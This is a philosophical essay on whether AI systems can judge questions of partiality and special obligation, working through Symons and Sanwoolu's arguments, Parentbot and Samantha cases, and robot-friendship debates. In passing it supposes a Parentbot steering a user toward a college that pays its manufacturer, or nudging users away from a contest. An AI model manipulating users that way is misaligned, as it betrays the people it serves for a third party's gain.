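# Can AI systems judge questions of partiality and personal obligation?

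## What partiality and personal obligation ask of a judge

Partiality, in moral philosophy, is special concern for particular people because of one's relationship to them. Parents feed their own children before other people's, and friends take each other's side. Few people think worse of them for this, but most of the same people also believe that everyone matters equally, and how these beliefs fit together is an old problem. The problem now involves machines too, because people ask chatbots what they owe their relatives, and some treat a chatbot as a friend. Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can judge such questions depends a good deal on what judging them involves.

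In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts*, Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) describe a girl who has left for school without her lunch. Her mother can bring it to her, but other children at the school have no lunch either, and they deserve to eat just as much as she does. Symons and Sanwoolu think that, other things being equal, the mother may give the food to her daughter. If she divided it among all the hungry children instead, her daughter would probably feel neglected, because a child expects her parents to favour her in some ways. Symons and Sanwoolu argue that the relationship would not exist if the child had no such expectation.

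The mother's duty to her daughter here is a special obligation, meaning one owed to some people and not to everyone. Natural duties, by contrast, are owed to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of a drinker at a bar who knows that somebody has poisoned the next person's glass. He must warn her, and so must anyone else who knows and is close enough to speak. A man has a special obligation if he has promised a friend to remind her, whenever she starts to drink, that she gave up alcohol for Lent. Others at the table may know about Lent too, but only he made the promise, which is part of the basic explanation of why he has the duty.

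The reasons behind the two sorts of duty differ in form. "A child is hungry" is an agent-neutral reason: it holds for anyone, whatever their relationships. "She is my daughter" is an agent-relative reason, one whose statement refers back to the person who has it. Thomas Nagel gave the difference a logical shape, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates with a phone call to a friend. Applied to the lunch, and with p standing for any person and A for any act, the two principles are:

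- If A will feed a hungry child, then p has reason to do A.
- If A will feed p's hungry child, then p has reason to do A.

The only formal difference is that p appears in the condition of the second principle. The mother has both reasons, while a teacher with a spare sandwich has only the agent-neutral one. The mother's additional reason comes from being the girl's mother, so the teacher lacks it even if the teacher is better placed to help. Standing at the school gate with food affects what the mother can do, but anyone standing there with food would have the same reason to feed a hungry child.

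A judge of the case therefore has to weigh at least two considerations, neither of which cancels the other. The lunch is an easy case. Symons and Sanwoolu mention a harder one, in which parents want their child to do well in college admissions but would still refuse to bribe the officials who decide. Favouring one's own child stops being right somewhere between the lunch and the bribe, and this literature offers no formula for finding that point.

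### Permitted and required partiality

The word "may" in the lunch case is ambiguous. *The Ethics of Partiality* (Lange, 2022), an overview of the philosophical debate, distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Permitted partiality allows a person to choose an outcome that is worse from an impartial standpoint because it is better for themselves or someone close to them. For example, a person could give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger without doing wrong, but could also choose the stranger. If partiality is required, a person who fails to show it wrongs the friend or the child.

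Lange distinguishes several ways in which duties of this kind are stronger than general duties. They require more sacrifice, so a father may have to risk his life to save his own child from a river even if he would not have to do so for a stranger's child. They often take priority when only one of two people can be helped, so a person may have to help his sister even if a stranger's need is somewhat more urgent. And they can sometimes justify harming a third party when an equal benefit to a stranger would not. Some philosophers accept permissions to be partial but no duties, some accept duties but no permissions, and a few reject both. Lange thinks both are part of common sense.

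Symons and Sanwoolu slightly blur the distinction between permission and obligation. Saying that a mother is "warranted" in feeding her daughter means that she may do so, but the daughter's grievance makes sense only if her mother had to. The difference matters when testing a judge, human or artificial, because two advisers can both give the lunch to the daughter and still disagree. One may think the mother could equally well have shared it out, while the other thinks that sharing it out would have been a small betrayal.

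### What could justify it

Philosophers have three main accounts of why partiality is justified. The first, which goes back to Bernard Williams, appeals to the agent's own projects. A person's deepest commitments make her who she is and give her life its point, and a morality that required her to drop them whenever a stranger would gain slightly more would leave her little reason to care about morality. Raising her daughter is such a commitment for the mother. As Lange notes, this account explains permissions to be partial well but duties badly, because a mother who gives up her daughter surely wrongs someone, whereas a drummer who gives up the drums does not.

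Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny defend different versions of the relationship view. On this view, the relationship between mother and daughter is valuable in itself, and valuing it properly involves seeing it as a source of special reasons. Most people would say something close to this. A critic can answer that the mother on her way to the school is thinking about a hungry girl and hardly at all about a relationship.

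Simon Keller takes that criticism as his starting point. On his individuals view, the reasons come from the daughter herself, from her hunger and her worth as a person. The relationship is an "enabler", a condition that lets those facts count as reasons for her mother in particular. Lange reports that this view may explain too much away. The other children are hungry and have worth too. If those facts give the mother no reason because no relationship enables them, then she has not put her daughter's claim ahead of theirs, since they had no claim on her.

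The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), in its revision of September 2026, still records no generally accepted account of partiality. The accounts differ over whether having partial reasons requires a life organised around commitments, a valuable relationship, or a relationship that makes another person's needs relevant. An argument that AI cannot have such reasons may therefore succeed on one account and fail on another.

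### The impartialist reply

All three accounts assume that partiality is at least sometimes justified at the ground level. William Godwin denied this in 1793. He imagined a fire in which one can save either the archbishop Fénelon, whose books would improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his wife or his mother. He asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that could change the answer.

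Few impartialists now go that far. More often, they accept partial duties in daily life but hold that these duties must be justified by how they serve everyone. Henry Sidgwick argued that affection gets people to do good that they would not otherwise do, and that people who have come to rely on their family suffer when it fails them. Parents also know their own children's needs better than strangers do. Peter Railton added that a person who always calculated the general good could not form loving relationships. Because those relationships are so valuable, he argued, someone who wants the best for everybody should cultivate the habits of a partial friend. Other theories apply impartiality to the choice of moral rules rather than to individual acts. Brad Hooker would assess those rules from a standpoint that counts everyone equally, and he expects the rules that pass to leave parents a lot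 of room to favour their children.

Critics object that the versions that aim directly at the best outcome make special obligations derivative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on these obligations. On these versions, if a friend would gain x units of good from my help and a stranger x + 1, and nothing else is at stake for the friendship or for my character, I ought to help the stranger. In the school example, the mother ought to give the sandwich to whichever child would get marginally more out of it. Railton's affectionate consequentialist would still give it to her daughter. On his theory that act would be wrong, though she was right to become the sort of person who does it. Most people find that a strange way to describe the mother. In *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, Brogaard (2023) defends what she calls moral partialism, the view that we have relationship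 duties which are neither identical to our impartial obligations nor derived from them.

Impartialists object that partiality disadvantages people who have no one to favour them, such as children without a parent to look out for them, and partialists cannot dismiss this objection. Lange imagines three people, A, B and C, who owe one another the same general duties. A and B become friends. Besides enjoying the friendship, each now has a claim to the other's help that will often outweigh C's. C has no share in the friendship and is worse off because of it. One answer is that A and B still owe C everything they owed before and merely owe each other more. That is a fair reply, but it does not help C much when B and C both need food and A has only one sandwich to give.

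Partialists and impartialists give the same answers in ordinary cases. If a mother asks a partialist and a rule-minded impartialist what to do with the lunch, both will tell her to feed her daughter, but they will give different explanations. An AI system that reasoned entirely impartially might give her the same advice. Whether it had judged well would depend on whether one is assessing its answer or its explanation.

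### Advisers and parties

The judge's task also depends on whose obligation is in question. An adviser judges what someone else owes, while a party judges its own obligations, as the mother does when she decides whether to leave work and drive to the school. When people ask chatbots about their families, the chatbot is usually an adviser. With a chatbot sold as a companion, the question is whether it owes its user anything and could judge what it owes.

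The logic of agent-relative reasons allows an outsider to advise well. The girl's aunt does not have the mother's reason, but she can see that the mother has it, and she can state it by replacing "my daughter" with "your daughter." Hooker makes the related point that a rule can require partiality and still be applied impartially. For example, one can apply the rule that parents must look after their own children to every parent alike. An adviser who did so would send the lunch to the daughter even without being fond of her.

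Philosophers have often wanted this sort of outsider as a judge. Adam Smith thought we should look at a conflict between our interests and another person's with the eyes of a third person who has no particular connection with either. Roderick Firth went further and imagined an ideal observer with no particular interests and no emotions. Richard Brandt and others have objected that such a being might not care about morality, or might fail to see what matters to the people involved. It is also unclear whether the observer should be loyal to anyone. If she is loyal to her own country, she is no model for foreigners, and if she is above loyalty, she may not be a model for people who are not. But an adviser needs to judge other people's loyalties correctly, not to be a model for them, and knowing the general rule may not be enough for that. Particularists in ethics hold that a fact that counts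 as a reason in one case may not count at all in another. The fact that a call would please my friend is normally a reason to make it, but not if he would be taking pleasure in somebody's misfortune.

*The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) traces special duties to who the agent is, how he is linked to others or what he has done, so such a duty binds only that agent. The aunt can tell the mother to take the lunch to school, or even take it herself. But giving excellent advice doesn't make her owe the girl what the girl's mother owes her.

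### Four things "genuine" may mean

Symons and Sanwoolu conclude that current AI cannot genuinely make judgements that weigh special obligations against fairness. They do not say which of several possible meanings of "genuinely" they intend, and whether AI can make these judgements depends on the meaning.

A mother who asks a chatbot whether to give the lunch to her daughter may want only a right verdict, meaning a correct answer to the moral question, however the chatbot reached it. If the chatbot correctly tells her to give her daughter the lunch, it has met this standard, though a coin flip would also meet it half the time.

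Requiring a verdict to be reached for the right reasons is a more demanding standard, because the verdict has to depend on the fact that makes it correct. We can test this by keeping the sandwich and the hungry children but making the woman a school cook with no child of her own there. If the chatbot still favours the same girl, perhaps because the message mentioned her first, then its original answer did not depend on her being the woman's daughter. This standard is harder to apply than it looks, because partialists and impartialists disagree partly about what counts as the right reason.

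Judging with moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong and being able to apply that grasp to new cases. Suppose the mother also serves the school's meals. She may favour her daughter with the lunch from home but not with the school's food, because as a server she has to treat the children alike. A judge who understood the first case would see this without needing a separate rule for canteen staff. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires anything more than such abilities, for instance some experience of relationships.

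Last, one might count a verdict as a judgement only if it binds the person who reaches it. The mother's judgement that she must go to the school commits her in a way that no one else's judgement does, and if she then stays at her desk she has failed her daughter. Being bound in this way is different from getting the answer right. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity where judges, doctors or citizens already have obligations to the people concerned, even if the system consistently reaches the conclusions that human experts would reach.

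The aunt's advice can be right, well reasoned and full of understanding, and nobody would call it fake just because the duty is not hers. If a chatbot's advice is defective merely because the chatbot does not owe the girl a lunch, then the aunt's advice is defective too. An objection to AI advisers therefore has to find fault with their verdicts, reasons or understanding, or explain why an adviser must at least be capable of having such duties. An objection to AI as a party to an obligation can directly address what binds the AI.

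### How a language model learns to answer

The chatbots in question are large language models (LLMs), systems trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants. An LLM is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Engineers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the average loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The resulting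 model can continue a text but does not reliably help anyone, so developers train it on sample conversations that show good answers. They then usually let it write its own answers, have people or other models score or compare them, and adjust the parameters to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. Each stage has an objective function, a formula yielding a single number that training makes as large or as small as possible. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model answers the mother's question by producing one token after another.

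### Sorting the limits

An epistemic limitation is a failure to know, understand or weigh something, which a system of the same kind might overcome. An ontological limitation comes from the kind of thing a system is, regardless of what it knows. Symons and Sanwoolu claim that AI has both. The ontological limitation they allege is that AI cannot take part in a close personal relationship, and the epistemic one is that it measures everything on a single scale of value. These labels don't show how fundamental a limitation is, so it helps to ask three questions about any claimed limitation.

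More information might fix the problem. A chatbot that advises the mother to share the lunch may not know that the school feeds any child who arrives without one. Human advisers often make this mistake too, and telling them the missing fact corrects it.

If different training or design would remove a limit on an AI system's judgment, the limit comes from how people have built these systems so far. For example, a model might know every relevant fact and still recommend equal shares each time because the people who scored its answers rewarded even-handedness. More facts will not help, but different scoring or a different design might. Such limits can be hard and expensive to fix, and they can affect every system on the market at once.

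In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues that artificial moral agents lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one, and that they therefore differ from human agents in moral status and in feeling. She concludes that we have grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions, especially where relationships and responsibility are involved. If she is right that these agents lack consciousness, and right about what follows, better data and better scoring will not remove those grounds.

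The line between the last two questions is not sharp. If designers changed a system enough, for example by giving it a body or a single life that it could lose, people may reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same kind of thing. People can also easily mistake an ordinary fact about duties for a limitation of a kind of being. The aunt cannot owe the girl what her mother owes her, but that is not because of the kind of being the aunt is, since she owes the same duties to her own children. To show that AI has an ontological limitation as a party, one would have to show that it could not stand in any relationship that creates such duties.

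## The argument that an AI cannot be a party to a close relationship

Symons and Sanwoolu set out to show exactly that, and they choose a hard case for themselves. They grant that AI companions may relieve loneliness and that users may come to prefer them to people. They even imagine a companion whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from a human partner's, and they ask what would still be missing. Their answer is that software cannot hold the obligations that make a relationship close. The argument has four steps:

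1. Special obligations partly constitute close relationships, so whatever cannot hold the obligations cannot be a party to the relationship.
2. These obligations depend on finitude, embodiment, exclusivity, a shared personal history and a place in society.
3. An AI system is at bottom an algorithm that can run in any number of copies at once, and it lacks these features.
4. An AI system therefore cannot hold the obligations, and people who believe they have a close relationship with one are mistaken.

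Symons and Sanwoolu write that finitude and the other features "mark" the obligations, which is a weaker claim than that the obligations depend on them. "Mark" could mean only that the features usually accompany the obligations. The conclusion follows only if nothing could have the obligations without the features.

### Obligations as part of the relationship

People can get many of the benefits of friendship without a friend. Symons and Sanwoolu, who call these benefits detachable, imagine a pill that removes the need for company, much as Ozempic reduces appetite. They also point out that someone deceived by a false friend can feel all the warmth of a true friendship. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* counts companionship itself among the goods that people give and receive as part of a relationship, so the pill could supply only the feeling of it.

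Symons and Sanwoolu think the pill mainly leaves out what people owe each other. Part of being a spouse is having certain duties, and someone who never favoured his friends would hardly be a friend. Parents also have duties to their child that would be out of place towards anyone else. A father who regularly lets his young daughter have cake and a sugary drink for breakfast is neglecting her, but he would be meddling if he stopped another adult from having them.

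These examples make it plausible that at least one party to a close relationship must owe something, but they don't show that every party must. A newborn baby's relationship with her parents is as close as any, yet she owes them nothing. In *Are friends electric*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) similarly point out that people's bonds with animals are neither equal nor fully mutual, yet many people hold them up as a model of friendship because animals are loyal and make no conditions. A dog owes nothing to its owner, even though she has duties to it. An AI that could owe nothing might therefore still be in a close relationship, as a baby or a dog can. This does not help much with products that companies sell as friends, partners or parents, because those roles come with duties.

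Symons and Sanwoolu's account of parenthood makes it harder for them to exclude machines. They insist that adoptive parents and step-parents have full parental duties, because the duties come from "the act and commitment of parenting" and not from biology. A machine that had fed a child, got her to school and helped with her homework for ten years would have done many of the acts of parenting. To exclude it, they have to find something that the commitment requires and the machine lacks, and their main candidate is finitude.

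### Samantha

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely writer named Theodore, who is going through a divorce, buys an operating system called Samantha and falls in love with her. She makes him more confident and less anxious around people. Then he discovers that she is talking with thousands of others at the same time.

Symons and Sanwoolu don't dispute Theodore's feelings for Samantha, but they doubt that she can love him back. Troy Jollimore, in an earlier philosophical essay on the film, *This Endless Space* (2015), also accepts that a person might develop feelings for a program. Symons and Sanwoolu call their argument against Samantha's love the argument from finitude. Human beings have limited time, energy and attention, and they die. Loving someone means giving much of that time, energy and attention to one person and giving up other lives one might have led. Samantha gives up nothing,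 since an hour with Theodore takes no time away from anyone else. Symons and Sanwoolu conclude that she has no capacity for love, rather than a larger one than ours.

Symons and Sanwoolu compare Samantha with a man who pretends to want a committed relationship. Commitment means giving up other possibilities, and faking it means keeping them while pretending to have given them up. Even so, the man is spending evenings he could have spent elsewhere, and he might come to mean what he says. Samantha has no possibilities to give up, and they think she isn't strictly lying either, because she has no hidden motive to misrepresent.

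Obligation is less closely tied to sacrifice than this argument requires. Suppose the mother's manager gives her the afternoon off and she has nothing else to do. Taking the lunch to school now requires almost no sacrifice, but she still owes it to her daughter. What she is willing to give up may show how committed she is, but it doesn't create the duty. A better reason to think scarcity matters is that special obligations often determine whom we should help first when we cannot help everyone. If Samantha could always help everyone, she would never have to put Theodore first. But a duty can exist even if no one ever has to act on it. A father has a duty to pull his children out of a river if they fall in, even if they never do.

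Symons and Sanwoolu also describe the algorithm behind Samantha as an abstract object, but this supports the argument less than it seems to. An abstract algorithm does nothing until a machine runs it. Theodore talks to a program running on particular machines with a record of what he has told it, and that running copy has a history with him that other copies lack.

Copying raises a puzzle about obligation. If a copy of an AI promises to wake Theodore at seven and an engineer duplicates it overnight, the two resulting copies are equally good candidates for the one that made the promise. Nobody has had to settle such a question about a human promise. Still, it would be odd to say that the promise never bound anything merely because an engineer could have made a duplicate.

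### Parentbot and the single place

Symons and Sanwoolu's other case starts with a sperm donor who has thousands of biological children. He could not be a real father to them all, because he could not even remember their names. Parentbot, an imaginary AI system that behaves like a parent towards its users, could talk to every child at once, respond to each one's interests and treat each as its favourite. The donor's obstacle is therefore that he is limited, but in Samantha's case the obstacle was supposed to be her lack of limits. Symons and Sanwoolu can reconcile these claims by saying that limits make a few relationships valuable and a thousand impossible, but they then need to explain what goes wrong when Parentbot has a thousand.

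They argue that the problem comes from competition. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, apply for the last place at a college. Each has a copy of Parentbot, and each copy tries to get the place for its own child. If the copies are equally good at this, neither child gains an advantage. But the same is true of two equally devoted human mothers, and competing doesn't make either of them less of a mother.

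The problem is more serious if Parentbot is a single parent with two children. A human parent in that position would try to be fair, and Symons and Sanwoolu observe that siblings usually learn to accept this. Siblings can still expect their parents to favour them over outsiders, but if every applicant uses Parentbot, there are no outsiders. Parentbot could manage the contest, perhaps by nudging Ana towards another college before she applies, but it could not give the only place to both children. Symons and Sanwoolu object that managing the contest would change a competition the children wanted to enter and make each of them less special.

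They compare Parentbot's position to the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994. Each person must decide whether to go to a popular bar without knowing what the others will do. The evening is unpleasant if too many people go, and less pleasant than it should be if too few do. Even with a full record of past attendance, no strategy works consistently, because people's choices depend on one another.

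Suppose that a hundred people might go to the bar, and that the evening is pleasant if at most sixty do. Count a pleasant evening as 1, a crowded one as −1 and staying at home as 0. A hundred copies of Parentbot each advise one person. They use the same records and reasoning, so they all make the same forecast unless they add some randomness. If they expect a quiet night, they send everyone, and everyone gets −1. If they expect a crowd, they send no one and the bar stays empty. Human advisers would at least make different mistakes. The copies could do much better by communicating and running a rota that sends sixty people each night, which would give each person an average of 0.6 a night. But each copy would then be keeping its own child at home four nights out of ten for the sake of the others, so it would not be treating that child as a favourite.

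So Parentbot could give every child unlimited attention and still be unable to favour them all. The same is true of people, such as a school counsellor with a hundred pupils, because nobody can favour everyone at once. The case also weakens the argument about Samantha, because an AI with many users still faces trade-offs. Even if Parentbot's attention is unlimited, college places are limited, so helping Ana can reduce Ben's chance of getting one.

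### Building scarcity in

If the trouble is that a Parentbot has too many children, a designer could limit the number. A Parentbot that served one family would not have to choose between Ana and Ben. Symons and Sanwoolu consider this limit and suggest several others. An AI could have a supply of "emotional energy" that runs down and needs recharging. It could remember important moments better than trivial ones, and forget some things altogether. It could also have a fixed lifespan and grow old with its user.

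They reply that such limits would not be enough. They say a party to a close relationship must also recognise different kinds of value and rank them, for instance when a daughter's prospects conflict with fairness to other applicants. They think current AI cannot do this, because training reduces every value to one number. So they concede that engineers could supply the finitude, and their case rests on the epistemic limitation. If they are wrong that training reduces every value to one number, they cannot appeal to finitude to exclude a Parentbot with one child.

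They could instead have replied that limiting a program to one user takes nothing away from the program unless it would have been better off with more. The mother loses something she wanted when she misses a concert to look after her daughter, but it is hard to say what Parentbot loses when a setting stops it from taking a second child. Some respondents in *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a survey of attitudes to robot pets, made the related complaint that they missed the free will and unpredictability of animals. One pointed out that real pets don't always want attention, and another that an owner can switch a robot off. They seem to have wanted a pet with a will of its own, so a robot that was unavailable for two hours a day would probably not have satisfied them.

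Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that nobody can be friends with an AI, because friends care about each other's good for its own sake and an AI has no good of its own. People can damage both a car and a camel, but what counts as good condition for a car depends on what people want cars for, whereas a camel's own eating and breathing serve its health, whatever people want from camels. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like cars in this respect.

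A chatbot that says it is unhappy may seem like a counterexample, so they imagine Lamentbot, which presents a character in despair so that therapists can practise responding to suffering. The software is working properly when the character is miserable. They conclude that we should not confuse what is good for the character with what is good for the program.

This argument does not depend on copying, so it would apply equally to a unique robot with a fixed lifespan. It is less clear that it applies to Parentbot. Friends have to care about each other's good, but a father owes his small child breakfast even if she does not care about his. Excluding Parentbot on these grounds would require the further claim that only a being with something to lose can owe anything to anyone, which may be true but needs its own argument.

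### The defence of robot friendship

The main defenders of friendship with robots wrote before Symons and Sanwoolu published their paper, and no one seems to have replied to it directly. The earlier arguments can still be applied to Parentbot.

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that robots can plausibly be "virtue friends". Aristotle considered this the highest kind of friendship, in which people admire each other and wish each other well, above friendships based on usefulness or pleasure. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher lists four conditions that philosophers often attach to it. The friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals and spend time together in varied circumstances. He thinks future robots may meet these conditions. He also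 makes the bolder claim that it is enough for a robot to behave consistently as though it meets them, because we can't see into our human friends' minds either and judge them by what they do.

Whether Parentbot passes this test depends on how much of its behaviour we look at. Ana and Ben each see a devoted parent. If they talk and find that it has told both of them "you come first", neither will go on believing it. A Parentbot that had only one child and stood by her for years might pass. Symons and Sanwoolu would answer that behaviour doesn't settle the matter, since they assumed from the start that the AI behaves just like a person. They have a point, because with software we have evidence besides behaviour, such as how its makers designed it and how many copies are running.

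Danaher anticipates the worry that a robot might betray its user for its manufacturer's benefit, and asks how this would differ from betrayal by a human friend. One difference is that a friend who betrays Ana has broken an obligation of her own, whereas if Parentbot steers Ana towards a college that pays its manufacturer, the manufacturer has wronged her, but it isn't obvious that Parentbot has. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* makes the related argument that robots can't be virtue friends because they are not moral agents who can deserve praise or blame. This argument would serve Symons and Sanwoolu better than the one from finitude. They already hold that people in close relationships are blameworthy when they fail in their obligations, and it would be strange for something that could never be blameworthy to have obligations.

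Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, think Aristotle's standard is too demanding. They also reject the common view that friends must feel love or something like it. People with depersonalisation disorder may know that they love their families without feeling it, and Weijers and Munn think it would be wrong to say such people cannot be friends. They count two people as friends if they wish each other well and if their rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the rest. They think some chatbots already meet both conditions.

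One of Weijers and Munn's examples is a parenting droid, a robot programmed to help a child develop in a healthy way. The droid does not simply do what the child says, and they count it as wishing her well because her good is among its goals. They answer the objection that it was only programmed to do so by saying that genes and upbringing program people too.

By this standard, Parentbot could be a friend to both Ana and Ben, whoever got the place, without putting either of them ahead of anyone else. Weijers and Munn exclude a con artist because he gives his victim's welfare such low priority, but a system that gave every user equally high priority would meet their standard. Even if they have shown that Parentbot can be a friend in their sense, Symons and Sanwoolu can still deny that it can be a parent, since they think parents must favour their own children.

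A third defence treats friendship as a matter of degree. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, argues that people can already, in theory, have some degree of friendship with social robots. Danaher's similar fallback position is that friendships for use or pleasure have value even when they are one-sided. He mentions soldiers in Iraq who gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. Ruby Jean Hornsby, who calls such bonds "quasi-friendships", thinks that some users who believe a robot is their friend are delusional, while others are playing make-believe.

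Symons himself has argued, with Abumusab (2024) in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, that agency comes in several kinds and degrees, and that looking for one sharp line between agents and non-agents gets in the way of thinking about the ethics of technology. Being an agent is not the same as being a parent or a friend. Still, if there is no sharp line for agency, Symons and Sanwoolu need to explain why there should be one for parenthood or friendship. A Parentbot that had helped one child for years, but could not be blamed if it stopped, would have some of what makes someone a parent and lack something important.

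### What follows for judgement

Even if Symons and Sanwoolu are right that no AI can be a parent, a spouse or a friend, the ontological argument alone gives no reason to reject an AI as an adviser. A childless judge in a family court can still rule on what a father owes his children. Like the aunt in the lunch case, she is judging a duty that she does not have. Being close to the parties can even disqualify a judge. The father's sister, for example, would have to step aside.

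The judge has no children, but she had parents and probably has friends, so she knows what it is to owe something to a particular person. Her example therefore doesn't show that someone who had never had a special obligation could judge one well. If Symons and Sanwoolu are right, no AI has ever had one. But finitude doesn't explain how having had a special obligation would help someone judge them.

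Parentbot also has a more ordinary problem, a conflict of interest. If Ana asks whether she should withdraw because Ben needs the place more, and Ben asks how to beat her, Parentbot is advising both sides. A lawyer would normally have to turn one of them away. Human advisers have this problem too, and Parentbot's makers could reduce it by keeping the two conversations separate or by telling both users about the conflict.

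More information would not remove the limits that Symons and Sanwoolu find in AI as a party to a close relationship. Parentbot could know everything about Ana and Ben, and there would still be only one place. A different design would remove several of the limits, since Parentbot's makers decide how many children it serves, how long it runs and whether it has a body. It could still be copied as long as it was software, but that possibility alone doesn't seem enough to cancel a duty. Two other limits, that it has nothing of its own at stake and that it cannot deserve blame, seem to come more from the kind of thing it is. But Lott and Hasselberger confine their argument to existing systems, and a machine that had to keep itself going, as a camel does, would be harder to class with cars.

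## The argument that an AI has only one scale of value

Symons and Sanwoolu's case against a Parentbot with a single child rests on their claim that training reduces every value to one number. If they are right, an AI adviser couldn't weigh a daughter's claim against fairness either, so it would not be much use to a mother who has to weigh them.

In Symons and Sanwoolu's main example, a man has promised to feed a friend's cat twice a day while the friend travels. On Friday night his favourite comedian is performing in a nearby city, and he can go only if he skips a feeding. Breaking the promise is wrong, and so is leaving the cat a little hungry for a few hours. But the evening matters to him, and Symons and Sanwoolu think most people would accept that he may sometimes, within reason, put his own interests ahead of a moral demand. In doing so he decides how important morality is in this case.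 People make similar decisions about beauty, for example when they choose how much discomfort to put up with for art. The mother with the lunch, by contrast, has to choose between two moral considerations, what she owes her daughter and what is fair to everyone.

Moral rationalists such as the philosopher Michael Smith deny that the cat case contains a real conflict. They hold that what a person ought to do is simply what morality requires, so any reason that seems to override morality is misleading. Symons and Sanwoolu side with critics such as Dale Dorsey, who think a person's own well-being can sometimes legitimately outweigh what morality requires. But Symons and Sanwoolu say an AI system is in the rationalist's position, because it has only one scale for measuring whether an action is justified.

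The argument that an AI has only one scale of value starts from how machine learning works. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in whichever direction improves the objective function, and "improves" has a clear meaning only if the function yields one number. If it yielded two, a change might raise one and lower the other, and nothing would determine whether the model had got better. Every consideration that affects training therefore has to be combined into a single number. Symons and Sanwoolu conclude that an AI must reduce agent-relative and agent-neutral considerations to one scale when it judges. They add that these optimisation methods stay agent-neutral even when developers customise them for particular people.

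The comparison with moral rationalism doesn't quite fit. A rationalist can recognise any number of kinds of moral consideration, including promises, hungry cats and daughters, but she denies that a comedian's show could outrank morality as a whole. A system with one scale could accept this, because it would trade any consideration, moral or not, for enough of another. If it gives the show 8 points, the promise 5 and the cat's hunger 1, it will recommend the show.

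### A scale can be partial

A single scale need not be agent-neutral, as some invented numbers for the school lunch show. Five children have no lunch, and the mother's daughter is one of them. If the mother shares the food, each child gets 4 units of benefit. If she keeps it for her daughter, the girl gets 10 and the others get nothing. (Sharing produces more in total because the first few bites do the most good.) When every child counts equally, sharing wins by 20 to 10. Now let the daughter count w times as much as anyone else. Keeping the lunch for her wins when

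10w > 4w + 16, which means w > 2.67.

At w = 3, keeping scores 30 and sharing scores 28, so the mother favours her daughter while still ranking her options by a single number. A father could use the same formula, put the extra weight on his own son, and rank the same outcomes differently. The formula refers to whoever is using it, and reasons that refer to the agent in this way are agent-relative. Parentbot's makers could easily write such a weight into its objective function.

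Philosophers call this sort of rewriting "consequentializing". Jamie Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that one can present very different moral theories as instructions to bring about the best outcome, as long as "best" may mean best relative to the agent. Douglas Portmore defended a similar project in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). A duty to keep promises, for instance, becomes a ranking in which my breaking a promise is worse, relative to me, than someone else breaking one. The rewritten theory gives the same verdicts as the original, but it doesn't explain them, because whoever wrote the ranking had to know the duties first.

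The lunch sum has the same gap, because it leaves the source of w unexplained. The mother ought to share if w = 2 but not if w = 3, and she cannot work out by arithmetic which weight is right.

A single weight w on the daughter's interests also doesn't work for every case. Suppose a college place is worth 100 units to whoever gets it, and a bribe would take it from another applicant and give it to the daughter. Bribery then scores higher than not bribing for any w above 1. At w = 3, the daughter's gain counts for 300 and the other applicant's loss for 100. A designer who wants to rule out the bribe has to add a penalty for corruption of more than 200, and a larger one for a better college. The designer can always find suitable numbers, but has to know already that bribery is wrong in order to choose them.

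Symons and Sanwoolu also argue that some values cannot be exchanged. People can pay for many of the services that a friend provides, but they can't buy a friend. If a professor sells grades, a high grade from him no longer shows that a student did good work, so there is less reason to want one. These are good examples of things that money cannot measure. But an overall score need not measure money, pleasure or anything else that the options contain. It may only record which option is judged better overall.

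A single score can represent a refusal to sell a friendship at any price. If the friendship is worth 12 points and M dollars are worth 10M/(M + 1,000) points, then a thousand dollars is worth 5 points, a million is worth about 9.99, and no sum reaches 12. But the score doesn't include the reason it would be wrong to take the money.

### Why a weighted sum misses the compromise

Some ways of combining values into one number do lose something important. Each of the mother's options can be scored on how well it serves her daughter and on how fair it is to the other children. Giving her daughter everything scores (10, 0), giving everything to the others scores (0, 10), and a clumsy compromise scores (4, 4). The usual way to combine two scores is a weighted sum. If the first score has weight a and the second 1 − a, the three options get 10a, 10(1 − a) and 4. One of the first two always gets at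 least 5, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise, whatever the weights are.

Many parents would choose the compromise, because it is the only option that doesn't completely fail somebody. A weighted sum never selects it, because alternating between the extremes, with everything for the daughter one day and nothing the next, averages (5, 5), which scores higher. But that average doesn't help a mother who has only one lunch and one decision to make.

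If the mother instead chooses the option whose lower score is highest, she compares 0, 0 and 4 and picks the compromise. This rule has its own faults, since it would prefer (4, 4) to (10, 3.9). But it also ranks the options by a single number, so the problem in this case comes from adding the scores, not from having one scale.

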